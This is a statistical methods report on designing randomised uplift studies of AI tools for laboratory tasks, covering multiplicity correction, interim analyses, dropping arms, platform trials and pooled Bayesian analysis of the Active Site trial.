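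Publicly funded British trials differ in whether and how they correct for multiple tests. Of the 90 trials with an efficacy analysis in *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials*, 33 corrected, 23 said they would not, and 34 didn't mention the issue. Among those that corrected, 16 used Bonferroni, 11 tested in a fixed order and three used Dunnett. Of 25 trials that allowed for Bonferroni when choosing their sample size, only ten used it in the analysis.

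A common view is that related treatments, such as two doses of one drug, need correction for multiple comparisons more than distinct ones do. In an earlier review of 23 trials, researchers corrected more often when the treatments were related (nine of 15 trials) than when they were distinct (two of eight). The British trials showed no clear pattern. Under reporting guidelines for multi-arm trials, researchers can choose whether to correct but should state whether they did.

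In uplift studies, whether to correct for multiple comparisons should depend mainly on the claim the researchers will make. A company that tests four versions of its model and will announce that "our AI gives uplift" if any of them succeeds has four chances of a false positive, so it should correct for them. If four companies each need an answer about their own model, it is reasonable to test each model at the 5% level, as long as the report warns that the results share a control arm.

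*Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* argues for controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, as a compromise. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/$K$. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. In the example with tools A to D, the third-smallest p-value, 0.030, is below 3 × 0.05/4 = 0.0375, so tools A, B and D are all significant. Zhang and colleagues used this method to compare how people with and without AI behaved across their sets of tasks.

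Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense for choosing several tools to study further, because a few false leads among many good ones do little harm. It makes less sense for a claim about one particular tool, because the threshold depends on the other tools' results. With four tools, a doubtful one needs a p-value of 5% or less if the other three clearly work, but 1.25% or less if they clearly don't.

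### False alarms and missed dangers

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes a study more likely to miss a real danger. Suppose one of four tools raises success from 18.8% to 40.4% and the other three do nothing, with 30 people per arm. Without correction, the study misses the dangerous tool 40% of the time and wrongly flags at least one useless tool 12% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction, those rates become 64% and 3%. The correction is worthwhile here only if a false alarm is more than about two and a half times as bad as a missed danger, which seems unlikely for a tool that could help someone make a weapon.

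The answer changes if dangerous tools are rare. If only one study in 20 includes such a tool, correction prevents about nine false alarms for each additional danger it causes studies to miss. Skipping correction would be right only if missing a danger were at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. For catastrophic risks, many people would still accept about nine false alarms to catch one more danger.

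A false alarm is also easier to correct than a missed effect, because researchers can follow it up with a two-arm trial of the flagged tool, whereas a tool whose effect was missed is unlikely to get another trial. This favours a lenient threshold for deciding what to investigate, followed by a strict one for claiming an effect. The 0.5% level in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would suit a confirmatory trial, but it would miss most of the effects testers are looking for if used to screen several small arms. The same guidelines favour estimates with confidence intervals over a verdict of significant or not, which lets decision-makers weigh the consequences of each kind of error for themselves.

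### Ruling out uplift above a threshold

All the tests so far ask whether uplift exists. A developer that wants to call a model safe has to show something different, that uplift is smaller than some unacceptable amount $M$. The test starts from the assumption that uplift is at least $M$, and rejects it if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval lies below $M$:

$$\hat{\Delta} + 1.645 \times SE < M$$

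Here $\hat{\Delta}$ is the estimated uplift. If the true uplift is $M$ or more, the study will wrongly clear the model at most 5% of the time.

This removes the incentive to run small studies, because a small sample makes the interval wide and the model harder to clear.

For 80% power, the number of people needed in each of two equal arms is

$$n = \frac{6.18\,V}{(M-\Delta)^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true uplift, $V$ is the sum of the two arms' variances as before, and 6.18 is the square of 1.645 + 0.84. Suppose 18.8% succeed without AI and the unacceptable uplift is 15 percentage points. If the AI is useless, the study needs about 84 people per arm to rule out 15 points. If the AI really adds 5 points, it needs about 207, because the true effect is closer to the threshold. Ruling out 10 points for a useless AI takes about 189.

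Researchers can test a ratio the same way on the log scale. If the AI has no effect, they need about 110 people per arm to rule out a doubling of an 18.8% base rate, and about 360 per arm for a 6.6% base rate.

A study can show that uplift exists and also rule out a dangerous amount, taken here as 15 points. With 500 people per arm and success rates of 18.8% and 24.8%, the one-sided limits on the uplift are about 1.7 and 10.3 points, so the AI helps, but by less than 15 points. With 75 people per arm and success rates of 18.8% and 28.8%, the limits are about −1.4 and 21.4 points, so the study can neither show that the AI helps nor rule out a dangerous amount of uplift.

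Extra arms also make it harder to rule out danger. If 150 people are split between a control arm and a bundle of useless tools, the study has 76% power to rule out an uplift of 15 points. With a control arm and four separate tool arms, the power is 44% for each tool and only about 15% for all four to pass at once. The claim that all four are below the threshold doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, because it can be wrong only if a tool above the threshold has passed its own 5% test. The bundle gives a much better chance of a clear answer, provided the weaker tools don't keep people from using the best one well.

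Hong and colleagues used an upper bound more loosely. Their pooled risk ratio for a typical laboratory task was about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and they concluded that effects above about 2.6 were unlikely. This is useful information, but they took the 2.6 from their results and hadn't set it as a threshold beforehand. A developer that wants to use an upper bound for a release decision should set $M$ in advance, based on how much uplift would be harmful.

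### Why the best-looking arm exaggerates

When a study has several AI arms, people tend to focus on the one with the best result. That arm's estimate is too high on average, even if the study is otherwise sound, because its result usually reflects both a good tool and lucky participants.

Suppose four tools are equally good and each raises success from 18.8% to 29.6%, an uplift of 10.8 points. With 30 people per arm, each arm's success rate has a standard error of about 8.3 points. The highest of the four results will be on average 1.03 standard errors, or 8.6 points, above the true rate. The best-looking tool will therefore appear to give about 19 points of uplift, nearly twice its true effect, and will seem better than the others even though all four are equal. If all four tools were useless, the best-looking one would still appear to add about 7 points.

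Adding arms increases the exaggeration because there are more chances for a lucky result and fewer people in each arm to average out the luck. In the same example, the exaggeration is 3.6 points with two AI arms of 50 people each and 10.6 points with five arms of 25.

Reporting only significant results has a similar effect. With 30 people per arm and a true uplift of 10.8 points, the observed difference has to reach about 18 points to be significant at the 5% level, so every significant estimate is at least two thirds too high. With a Bonferroni correction for four arms, it has to reach about 25 points, more than twice the true uplift. Correcting for multiple tests reduces the number of false claims, but it makes the estimates that are still significant more exaggerated.

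The cleanest remedy is to test the apparent winner again with new participants and estimate its uplift only from their results. If that is too expensive, researchers should report every arm and avoid using the top estimate to plan the next study. In this example, a planner who expects 19 points of uplift would recruit about 66 people per arm for 80% power, but detecting the true uplift of 10.8 points would take about 190 per arm.

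## Can interim analyses and dropping arms make a larger study affordable?

Adding one more participant to the Active Site trial would have cost much less than the average of $12,400, because most of the trial's $1.9 million went on fixed costs, according to Righetti's essay for METR. If "most" means more than half, variable costs were less than $950,000, or about $6,200 per participant. Pay probably accounts for much of that. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, so at an assumed $20 an hour each would have earned about $3,000.

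On these figures, an extra arm of 75 people would cost less than $470,000, a quarter of the price of a new trial. The five-arm study of 375 people from the earlier example would add as much as $1.4 million to the bill. Filling an extra arm with people from the existing arms adds little to the bill but greatly reduces the study's power.

Each additional arm also adds some costs of its own. Hong and colleagues kept their two arms in separate rooms and split participants between morning and afternoon sessions to fit everyone in. Five arms would need more rooms or more sessions, and a separate internet filter for each set of tools.

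Few other uplift studies have published their costs. METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first developer trial, or roughly $74,000 for 246 tasks. For comparison, Righetti estimates that two biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun on a new model, but he notes that models tend to "beat" them within months.

Interim analyses reduce the number of participants, so they save only the part of the budget that depends on that number.

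### Why repeated looks need stricter thresholds

An interim analysis is a planned look at the data before the study ends. In a group-sequential design, researchers test the results after each group of participants and stop if the evidence is strong enough.

A study with interim analyses can't use the ordinary 5% threshold every time it tests the data. Early results vary widely because they come from few people, and each additional test raises the probability of a false positive. If the AI has no effect, two equally spaced tests at the 5% threshold produce at least one false positive about 8% of the time, and five produce at least one about 14% of the time.

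Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, illustrate this with a simulated trial in which the true success rate is 30% in both arms. With 143 people per arm, one arm had 45 successes and the other 29, which gave a p-value of 0.042. Researchers who stopped then would have reported an effect that did not exist. By the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but that was only 4.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.212.

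The remedy is to share the 5% among the looks. Two schemes are common:

- **Pocock** uses the same threshold every time. With five looks, each two-sided p-value has to be below about 0.016.
- **O'Brien-Fleming** is very strict at first and relaxes later. With five looks, the final p-value has to be below about 0.04, close to the usual 0.05.

Alpha spending is a more flexible version. Researchers choose in advance how much of the 5% false-positive rate they will have used by the time any given share of the data is in, then calculate the threshold at each look from that schedule. If they planned a look when 50% of the data was in but did it at 53%, the overall false-positive rate still stays within 5%.

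The next table applies both schemes to the earlier two-arm example, with 150 people, success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and a one-sided 5% test. Researchers run one interim analysis, after 75 people, and every result is available immediately.

| Design | Threshold at the interim look | Threshold at the end | Power | Average number of people if the AI works as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis at the end | None | 5% | 91% | 150 |
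| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.9% | 4.7% | 91% | 120 |
| Pocock | 3.0% | 3.0% | 88% | 106 |

An O'Brien-Fleming stopping rule reduces the number of participants by a fifth on average, with almost no loss of power. But in a study of 150 people, 30 fewer participants at $6,200 each saves less than $190,000, about a tenth of what the Active Site trial cost. The researchers also still need enough money for all 150 people, because only some studies stop at 75.

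Medical trials show the same trade-off. In simulations, *Online control of the False Discovery Rate in group-sequential platform trials* found that O'Brien-Fleming had more power at equal sample sizes, while Pocock always saved more participants. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* redesigned a finished trial of blood cancer treatments under each scheme. The O'Brien-Fleming version needed 702 patients and would have continued after the second interim analysis, while the Pocock version needed 838 but would have stopped at that point because the treatment looked unpromising.

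### Tests that allow a look at any time

Some tests keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% no matter how often researchers check the data or when they stop the study. Researchers can build such a test as a series of fair bets against the claim that the AI has no effect.

Suppose the researchers pair each person who has AI with one who doesn't, and ignore pairs in which both succeed or both fail. If the AI is useless, the person with AI is equally likely to be the one who succeeded or the one who failed in each remaining pair. The researchers start with $1 and bet 49% of their money on the person with AI each time, at even odds. Their money is multiplied by 1.49 if that person succeeded and by 0.51 if the other did. If the AI is useless, these bets are fair, so the researchers can't expect to profit, and their chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality).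 They can therefore check after every pair, and announce an effect if they reach $20.

With the success rates in the example, this takes about 115 people on average. But the number varies widely, and only about three quarters of studies would reach that point within 150 people, compared with 91% power for a single test at the end. The example also uses the best stake for the assumed effect, and a stake based on a worse guess would slow the growth. This method is a poor choice for a trial with one or two planned looks, but makes more sense for a study with no fixed end.

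### Stopping when success looks unlikely

Researchers can also stop a study for futility, when it seems unlikely to find an effect. They usually judge this by conditional power, the probability that the final result will be significant given the data so far. According to Ciolino and colleagues, researchers typically stop if conditional power falls below 10% to 20%.

Conditional power depends on what the researchers assume about the people they haven't studied yet. In the two-arm example, suppose the arms are level after 75 people. If the planned effect holds for the remaining 75, the study has a 41% chance of a significant result. If the AI has no effect on them, the chance is 1%. Researchers could therefore use the same data to justify either continuing or stopping.

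SHINE, a trial of blood sugar control after a stroke, shows how little a futility rule can reduce a study's size. The researchers planned to enrol 1,400 patients and stopped for futility after the fourth interim analysis, when they had enrolled 1,151. Outcomes were favourable for 20.5% of patients in one arm and 21.6% in the other.

A futility rule doesn't add false positives, because it only removes chances to claim an effect. But it reduces power, since some of the stopped studies would have found a significant effect if they had continued.

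### How delay uses up the savings

All these savings are calculated as if researchers knew each person's result before recruiting the next. In practice, they keep recruiting while they wait for results, and statisticians call the people who join during the wait pipeline participants. If a study recruits $\lambda$ people per month and each result takes $m$ months, there are about $\lambda m$ pipeline participants at each interim analysis, unless the study fills all its places first.

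A trial of a stroke operation in Brazil, described by Ciolino and colleagues, stopped at its first interim analysis because the operation clearly worked. The researchers had planned to enroll 690 patients. By the time they had 90-day results for 174, they had enrolled 221. That was still 469 fewer patients than planned, because three months is short compared with the time it takes to recruit 690 people.

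*Evaluating the impact of outcome delay* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2023) gives a less favourable example. A trial with one analysis needs 196 people. A three-look O'Brien-Fleming version has analyses after 66, 134 and 200 results. The researchers recruit eight people a month and wait a year for each result, so by the time the first 66 results are in, they have recruited another 96 people. By the second analysis, everyone is in the trial.

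If the treatment worked as planned, that design would use about 168 people on average without the delay, 14% fewer than the trial with no interim looks. With the delay, it would use about 199, slightly more than the trial with no interim looks. These averages are calculated from the standard boundaries, assuming that the trial stops early only for benefit. Even with the delay, the design would finish sooner on average, since the researchers can report as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

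### Dropping arms in the STAMPEDE trial

Multi-arm multi-stage designs apply interim analyses to each arm separately. The study begins by comparing several treatments with one control arm, and at each interim analysis the researchers stop recruiting to treatments that show too little benefit. Royston, Barthel and colleagues (2011), in *Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes based on stopping guidelines*, trace the approach to a two-stage design from 2003.

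The best-known example is STAMPEDE, a British-led trial for men with advanced prostate cancer that began in 2005. *Issues in applying multi-arm multi-stage methodology to a clinical trial* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2009) describes its design. Five arms each added one or two drugs to standard hormone therapy, and a control arm received hormone therapy alone. The trial assigned two men to the control arm for every one it assigned to each of the other arms.

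The final outcome was how long the men lived, which takes years to measure. For the interim analyses, the researchers used a faster outcome, the time until the cancer progressed or the man died of it. They reasoned that a drug that doesn't delay progression is very unlikely to extend life. They measured effects with the hazard ratio, the rate of bad outcomes in the treated arm divided by the rate in the control arm, and hoped for a ratio of 0.75.

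| Stage | Outcome | Bad outcomes in the control arm before the look | Hazard ratio needed to continue | One-sided significance level | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progression | 114 | 1.00 or lower | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | Progression | 215 | 0.92 or lower | 25% | 95% |
| 3 | Progression | 334 | 0.89 or lower | 10% | 95% |
| 4 | Survival | 400 | Final test | 2.5% | 90% |

The early tests are deliberately easy to pass. At the first look, a drug only has to do no worse than the control. Many useless drugs pass, but an effective drug has a 95% chance of passing each interim look. If the four stages were independent, an effective drug would pass all of them only $0.95^3 \times 0.90 = 77\%$ of the time. Because the results of successive looks are correlated, the expected overall power was higher, at about 85%.

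*Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) reports the outcomes of the trial's interim analyses. The first led to no changes. At the second, in early 2011, the hazard ratio for the drug celecoxib was 0.98, above the maximum of 0.92 required to continue, so the trial stopped recruiting to both arms that included it. More than 2,000 men had joined the trial by then. The trial's independent committee had rehearsed its response to hypothetical results beforehand, and staff removed the two arms from the randomisation system on the day of the decision.

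In November 2011 the researchers added an arm to STAMPEDE for a newer drug, abiraterone. The addition took 18 months from the first idea to the first patient, and 83 of 104 hospitals were ready on the opening day. For another proposed addition, they estimated that a comparison inside STAMPEDE would cost about 60% as much as a separate trial.

STAMPEDE has since enrolled more than 10,000 patients, according to *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine*. Its control arm had over 200 bad outcomes before the trial dropped any arms, whereas the Active Site trial's control arm had five successes in total.

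### A two-stage uplift study with 150 people

An uplift study could copy the idea on a small scale. Suppose 150 people are available for four AI tools and a control arm. In a single-stage study, each arm gets 30 people. In the two-stage version:

1. Researchers assign 15 people to each of the five arms, which uses 75 people.
2. They keep the tool with the most successes, choosing at random if there is a tie, and drop the other three.
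3. They split the remaining 75 people between that tool and the control arm.
4. They compare the two, which now have about 52 people each.

A final test that includes the first-stage data can't use the ordinary 5% threshold, because the chosen tool probably did well in that stage partly by luck. If all four tools were useless, an ordinary test would give a false positive nearly 10% of the time. Requiring a one-sided p-value below about 2.4% brings this back to 5%. Alternatively, the researchers can test only the 75 people from the second stage, whose results didn't affect the choice. That test can use the 5% threshold, and its estimate of uplift isn't inflated by the selection.

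The table shows the chance of keeping the best tool and detecting its effect. The best tool raises success from 18.8% to 40.4%. The single-stage study uses Dunnett's correction for four comparisons, so all three designs limit false positives to 5%. The figures use exact probabilities for the first stage and the usual approximation for the final test.

| The other three tools | Chance of dropping the best tool | Two-stage, all the data | Two-stage, new participants only | Single-stage |
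|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 20% | 59% | 54% | 39% |
| Half as effective | 49% | 41% | 35% | 39% |

When one tool stands out, the two-stage design has 59% power, compared with 39% for a single-stage design with the same number of people, even though it drops the best tool one time in five. When the other tools also help, 15 people per arm are too few to tell them apart, and most of this advantage disappears, but the tool the design keeps usually gives some uplift too. If all four tools are equally good, the two-stage study finds an effect 84% of the time, and the single-stage study finds at least one 74% of the time.

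Keeping the best two tools instead of one would cut the risk of dropping the only useful tool from 20% to about 7%. But the second stage would then have three arms, so each would finish with 40 people instead of 52.

The first stage often drops a useful tool when few people succeed without AI. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the Active Site trial, and the one useful tool again multiplies that rate by 2.15, researchers can expect about one success among 15 controls and two among the 15 people with the useful tool. With so few successes, they would drop that tool 45% of the time.

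STAMPEDE dealt with rare or slow outcomes by judging the arms on an outcome that occurs earlier and more often. An uplift study could use an intermediate laboratory step in the same way. In the Active Site trial, the AI arm did better on most steps but not on the main outcome, so judging arms on an early step might mean keeping a tool that doesn't improve the main outcome. That would only waste some participants. It would be worse to drop a tool that helps only with the last and hardest steps. Researchers should choose an early outcome that such a tool would also affect, or keep the tool regardless of its early results.

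### Would this have worked for the Active Site trial?

An interim analysis would have barely reduced the number of participants in the Active Site trial, because Hong and colleagues randomised all 153 people in a single batch, before any results were available. Results also came late. People could not try to produce the virus until they had grown cells successfully, and another task only opened at session 23 of 39. Stopping at week five would have saved three weeks of pay and laboratory time, but many people might have finished in those weeks.

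Two cohorts of about 75 would fix this. If the second cohort starts after the first has finished, nobody is partway through the study at the interim analysis, and the two-stage design works as described. The laboratory could also be half the size. But the study would take at least 16 weeks instead of eight, with staff and rent to pay throughout. Since most of the cost is fixed, running a longer study could easily cost more than it saves by enrolling fewer participants.

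A better reason to split the study is that after the first cohort, researchers can count the total successes without knowing which arm they came from. The Active Site plan implied that about 30% of all participants would complete the three core tasks, or 22 people in a cohort of 75. At the actual rate, there would have been four or five. The researchers would have learned that their assumed base rate was far too high while they could still recruit more people, allow more time or choose an easier outcome. This would have helped the trial more than any stopping rule, because its main weakness was a wrong guess about the base rate. Since nobody compares the arms, the check has essentially no effect on the false positive rate.

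Short tasks suit interim analyses much better than long ones. When people answer a written question or finish a programming task within a day, researchers have results for nearly all the tasks assigned so far when they run an interim analysis. They can also drop a tool mid-study and give its share of the remaining tasks to the other tools.

### Adding arms for new models

Developers release new models faster than researchers can run laboratory trials. Righetti counted four launches during the Active Site study. If a study's second cohort uses different models from the first, combining the cohorts averages over two different treatments. Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners want developers to guarantee access to fixed model versions for the length of a study. That would keep the treatment the same across cohorts, but the results might apply to models that people no longer use.

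Alternatively, a study can add new models as new arms. Medical researchers call a study that keeps adding and dropping arms a platform trial. Each new arm needs a control group, and researchers may want to include controls who have already finished. These are called non-concurrent controls because they were studied at a different time from the arm they are compared with.

The danger is that something other than the AI has changed. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that even the same people would perform differently six months later, because they would be more used to language models. Search engines also improve, and laboratory staff get better at running the study.

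Suppose the success rate without AI rises from 18.8% to 25.8% between two waves, and researchers test a useless new tool on 30 people in the second wave.

| Controls used | False positives with a 5% test |
|---|---|
| 30 from the second wave | 5% |
| 30 from each wave, combined | 10% |
| 30 from the first wave | 16% |

Adding the older controls cuts the standard error by about 15%, but it doubles the rate of false positives. If success rates had fallen instead, the older controls would have hidden real uplift. STAMPEDE avoided this problem by comparing abiraterone only with men who joined the control arm after the abiraterone arm opened. An uplift study should do the same for its main result, which means recruiting new controls with every new arm.

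A regression that includes the date can correct for the change if time affects every arm equally. It probably doesn't here, because practice with chatbots helps people who have a chatbot much more than people who don't. Statistical models that borrow controls from separate studies have the same problem.

Delayed results also make platform trials less efficient. *Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput* (Mukherjee and Wason, 2026) found in simulations that a platform tested far fewer treatments than planned once the wait for results exceeded about two thirds of the time needed to recruit one arm. To stay efficient, a platform trial with an eight-week laboratory task would therefore have to recruit slowly, taking at least 12 weeks per arm. With 75 people per arm, that means recruiting no more than about six people per arm per week.

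### Adaptive allocation

Adaptive allocation changes the odds of assignment as results come in, so that more new participants join the arms that are doing well. This is ethically appealing in medicine because more patients get the better treatment. That argument doesn't apply to misuse studies, where nobody benefits from having the tool that works best.

The statistical case for adaptive allocation is mixed. In a study of several tools, assigning fewer people to the least promising ones has the same advantage as dropping arms. But comparisons with the control arm become less precise if too few people are left in it. A two-arm study that moves from an even split to three people with AI for every one without needs a third more participants for the same precision. Adaptive allocation also increases the bias from changes over time. If most of the controls joined early and most of the AI users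 joined late, any general improvement in performance looks like uplift. If researchers use adaptive allocation at all, they should fix the control arm's share and compare people only with others who joined at about the same time. With 15 people per arm and an eight-week wait, dropping arms at one planned interim analysis is simpler and nearly as flexible.

### A continuous trial

Righetti proposes trials twice a year. He also suggests that if decision-makers ever need constant evidence, researchers could run a "continuous" trial, in which they keep recruiting participants and observe how performance changes as new models come out.

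A continuous trial could replace two 150-person trials a year by recruiting 25 people a month, or about 12 per arm. With the success rates assumed for the Active Site trial, one month's recruits would give 33% power and three months' would give 68%. Several important models appear in three months, so the trial would provide little evidence about any one of them. It could track the uplift from the best tools available at the time, which is closer to what a government wants to know. It would also always have recent controls, and a trained team would stay together instead of starting again for every study.

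A trial with no end date needs a test that stays valid however many times researchers check the results. If they ran an ordinary 5% test every month on all the data so far, they would eventually announce an effect even if AI had none. The betting test described earlier would prevent this, but researchers would have to restart it, or gradually give old results less weight, to detect that a new generation of models had become more useful. Each restart adds another chance of a false positive, so they would have to divide the 5% among the restarts.

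### Stopping for "no effect" when the question is safety

A developer that stops an uplift trial for futility gets the answer it wanted, sooner and at lower cost. Futility rules are based on the assumption that the people running a study would be disappointed to find nothing, as a drug company is when it stops a trial and gives up on a product it had hoped to sell.

There is also little evidence at that point. Suppose researchers in the two-arm example stop after 75 people if the AI arm is doing no better than the control arm. They would stop only 2% of the time if the AI's uplift is as large as planned, and 14% of the time if it is half as large (10.8 percentage points). If they stop with seven successes among 37 people in each arm, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about −18 to +18 points, so the AI might still nearly double the success rate. Ciolino and colleagues also warn that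 stopping for futility tends to make the estimated effect too small.

Dropped arms are even less informative. In the two-stage example, if 3 of 15 people succeed with a tool and 3 of 15 controls succeed, the tool could still raise the success rate by up to 29 percentage points. Dropping it means that another tool looked like a better use of the remaining participants, so a developer can't present that decision as evidence that the dropped tool is safe.

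A safer rule is to stop early and conclude that an AI is safe only if the data already rule out the unacceptable amount of uplift, using a strict threshold for the early look. In the earlier case, 84 people per arm gave 80% power to rule out 15 points of uplift for a useless AI. With an O'Brien-Fleming threshold, that study would stop at a halfway look about 27% of the time, so most studies of harmless tools would have to run to the end.

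Stopping early because uplift is already clear is less risky. The estimate will be somewhat too high, as with any result selected because it is large, but the developer can add safeguards at once and relax them if later evidence shows less uplift. In either case, the researchers should write down the rule before the study starts, and only a committee independent of the developer should see the interim results.

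## Can pooled analysis detect modest uplift?

Stopping rules reduce the number of participants a study needs. Pooled analysis is meant to get more information from the same participants by combining results that a simple comparison would keep separate. Researchers can pool results in four ways, each of which relies on a different assumption.

| Pooling across | Example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
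| Tasks | One estimate of uplift from five laboratory tasks | AI helps about as much with one task as with another |
| AI arms | All the AI arms together against the control arm | The tools have similar effects, or only their average matters |
| Studies | Several trials of the same task | The tasks, controls and users are comparable |
| Steps within a task | How far each person got, instead of pass or fail | People who get further are closer to succeeding |

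### Partial pooling

Suppose a study estimates the uplift from several tools. Researchers could treat the tools as unrelated and report each estimate by itself, or treat them as identical and report only the average. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each estimate towards the average:

$$\text{pooled estimate} = w\,\hat{\Delta}_i + (1-w)\,\bar{\Delta}, \qquad w = \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is an arm's own estimate, $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average across arms, $t$ is the standard deviation of true uplift across arms, and $s$ is the standard error of the arm's estimate. An estimate can differ from the average because the tool really is better or worse, which contributes variance $t^2$, or because of chance, which contributes $s^2$. The weight $w$ is the share of this variance that comes from real differences.

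In the example with 150 people, four AI arms and a control arm, each arm has 30 people and each uplift estimate has a standard error of 0.115. If the true spread between tools is 5 percentage points, the weight on each tool's own estimate is $0.05^2/(0.05^2+0.115^2)$, or about 0.16. Suppose one tool appears to add 35 points and the other three appear to add 15 each, for an average of 20. Partial pooling cuts the leading tool's estimate from 35 points to about 22.

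That calculation shrinks the estimate slightly too much when the arms share a control. A low control result by chance raises all four estimates equally, so it can't explain why one tool looks better than another. Only the error in the tool's own arm matters for that comparison. It is about 9 points, which gives a weight of 0.24 and an estimate of about 24 points.

Partial pooling greatly reduces the exaggeration that comes from picking the best-looking arm. In the earlier example of four equally good tools, pooling with a 5-point spread would cut the best-looking tool's apparent uplift from about 19 points to about 13, closer to the true 10.8.

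But if one tool is much better than the rest, partial pooling understates its advantage. Suppose one tool adds 21.6 points and the other three add nothing. With the same assumed spread, the pooled estimate for the useful tool averages only about 9 points. Underestimating the effect by that much is a serious error if the tool might help someone build a weapon.

### Four arms reveal little about the spread

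The weight depends on $t$, the true spread between tools, which a study with four arms can hardly estimate. If the tools were identical, chance alone would give their estimates a standard deviation of about 9 points. With a true spread of 5 points, the standard deviation would be about 10. A standard deviation calculated from only four estimates varies so much that it would usually fall between 3 and 18 points in either case. A test for differences between the tools, with a 5% false positive rate, would detect a 5-point spread about 11% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 170 arms of 30 people each.

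In the example with estimates of 35, 15, 15 and 15 points, the 95% interval for $t$ runs from 0 to about 36 points. The weight on the leading tool's own result could therefore be anything from 0 to 94%.

Researchers have to fill this gap with a prior, a statement of which values they consider plausible before seeing the data. A Bayesian analysis combines the prior with the data. The next table shows how much the assumed spread affects the results for the leading tool.

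| Assumed true spread between tools | Weight on the tool's own result | Pooled estimate of uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5% | 21 points |
| 5 points | 24% | 24 points |
| 10 points | 55% | 28 points |
| 20 points | 83% | 33 points |

A prior that assumes uplift varies little between arms is easy to defend if the arms contain versions of the same model, but hard to defend if one has a chat model and another has specialist software. With three or four arms, researchers should choose the prior before the study and report the results under at least one alternative. Otherwise a developer could make an alarming result look ordinary by assuming that all the tools have similar effects.

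### Combining all the AI arms

Researchers can also compare everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't. In the example, that means 120 people against 30. The table compares the power of this test with the chance that at least one of the four tools shows a significant effect under Dunnett's correction.

| True uplift of the four tools | Combined test | At least one tool significant |
|---|---|---|
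| All add 21.6 points | 82% | 74% |
| One adds 21.6 points, three add 10.8 | 49% | 49% |
| One adds 21.6 points, three add nothing | 16% | 40% |

Combining the arms raises power by 8 points when the tools are equally good and lowers it by 24 when only one works. With one useful tool, the average uplift across the four is only 5.4 points, which could easily give readers false reassurance. People who misuse AI will look for the tool that works, so the average is usually the wrong number for judging the danger.

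The combined test has more power with a larger control arm, because the 30 controls contribute most of its error. With 50 controls and 25 people per tool, its power rises from 82% to 90% when all four tools are equally good. A two-arm trial of a single tool has only slightly more power, at 91%, and the design with four tools also gives a rough estimate of each tool's effect.

Combining arms is therefore a reasonable main analysis when they contain similar chat models from different companies. Making it the first test in a fixed sequence would be risky unless the researchers are confident that the tools are similar. If only one of four tools were useful, the sequence would end at the first test 84% of the time.

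### Active Site's analysis of five tasks

The Active Site trial had only one AI arm, but it had several tasks to pool. After only nine people completed the three core tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the pass-or-fail results for those tasks and two others, accurate pipetting and measuring RNA. With 153 people and five tasks, that made 765 results. In simplified form, the model for person $i$ and task $j$ is

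$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + u_i + b_j \times \text{AI}_i$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance of success, $a_j$ describes how easy the task is, $u_i$ is the person's general skill, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 for people with AI and 0 for everyone else, and $b_j$ is the effect of AI on that task. The model partially pools the five effects. It also allows for the fact that a skilled person tends to do well on several tasks, so it doesn't treat the 765 results as independent.

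| Analysis | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Probability that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary test, core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Not calculated |
| Pooled model, core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 77.8% |
| Pooled model, a typical task | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 85.5% |

The estimate for the core tasks changed direction because the AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks, and these tasks had far more successes than the combined outcome. The "typical task" in the last row is a hypothetical new task of the same general kind.

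Pooling made the interval for the core tasks about half as wide on the log scale as in the primary test, an improvement that would normally take about four times as many participants. Some of this improvement comes from the prior and from the assumption that the tasks are similar. The interval still includes both no effect and the ratio of 2.15 that the researchers designed the trial to detect. AI probably helped (77.8% probability), but there is more than a one in five chance that it made no difference or did harm.

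The 1.32 estimate also depends on the model treating the poor result for DNA assembly as mostly bad luck and pulling it towards the better results on the other tasks. DNA assembly was the only task on which the AI arm did worse (a risk ratio of 0.85), and nobody can complete the core tasks without it. It may really differ from the other tasks, because Hong and colleagues found that the chatbots often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials for it. If AI doesn't help with DNA assembly, strong results on pipetting are little evidence that AI helps people complete the core sequence.

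The data don't clearly show whether the effects of AI are similar across tasks. The researchers compared statistical models by how well they predicted results left out of the fit, and the partially pooled model beat one with separate effects for each task by only 1.8 points. By a common rule of thumb, differences below about 4 points are too small to matter. Accounting for each person's skill improved the score by more than 50 points, so the data strongly support including it.

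The tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, and more people in the AI arm did so. Among those who had grown cells, 14 of 53 in the AI arm and 9 of 42 in the internet arm produced the virus, so the success rate was 1.23 times as high in the AI arm. Among all participants it was 1.54 times as high, so part of the AI arm's advantage in producing the virus may just reflect its advantage in growing cells. Participants also chose which tasks to spend time on, and the researchers released the tasks at different times. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that these features make it hard to isolate the effect of AI on any one task.

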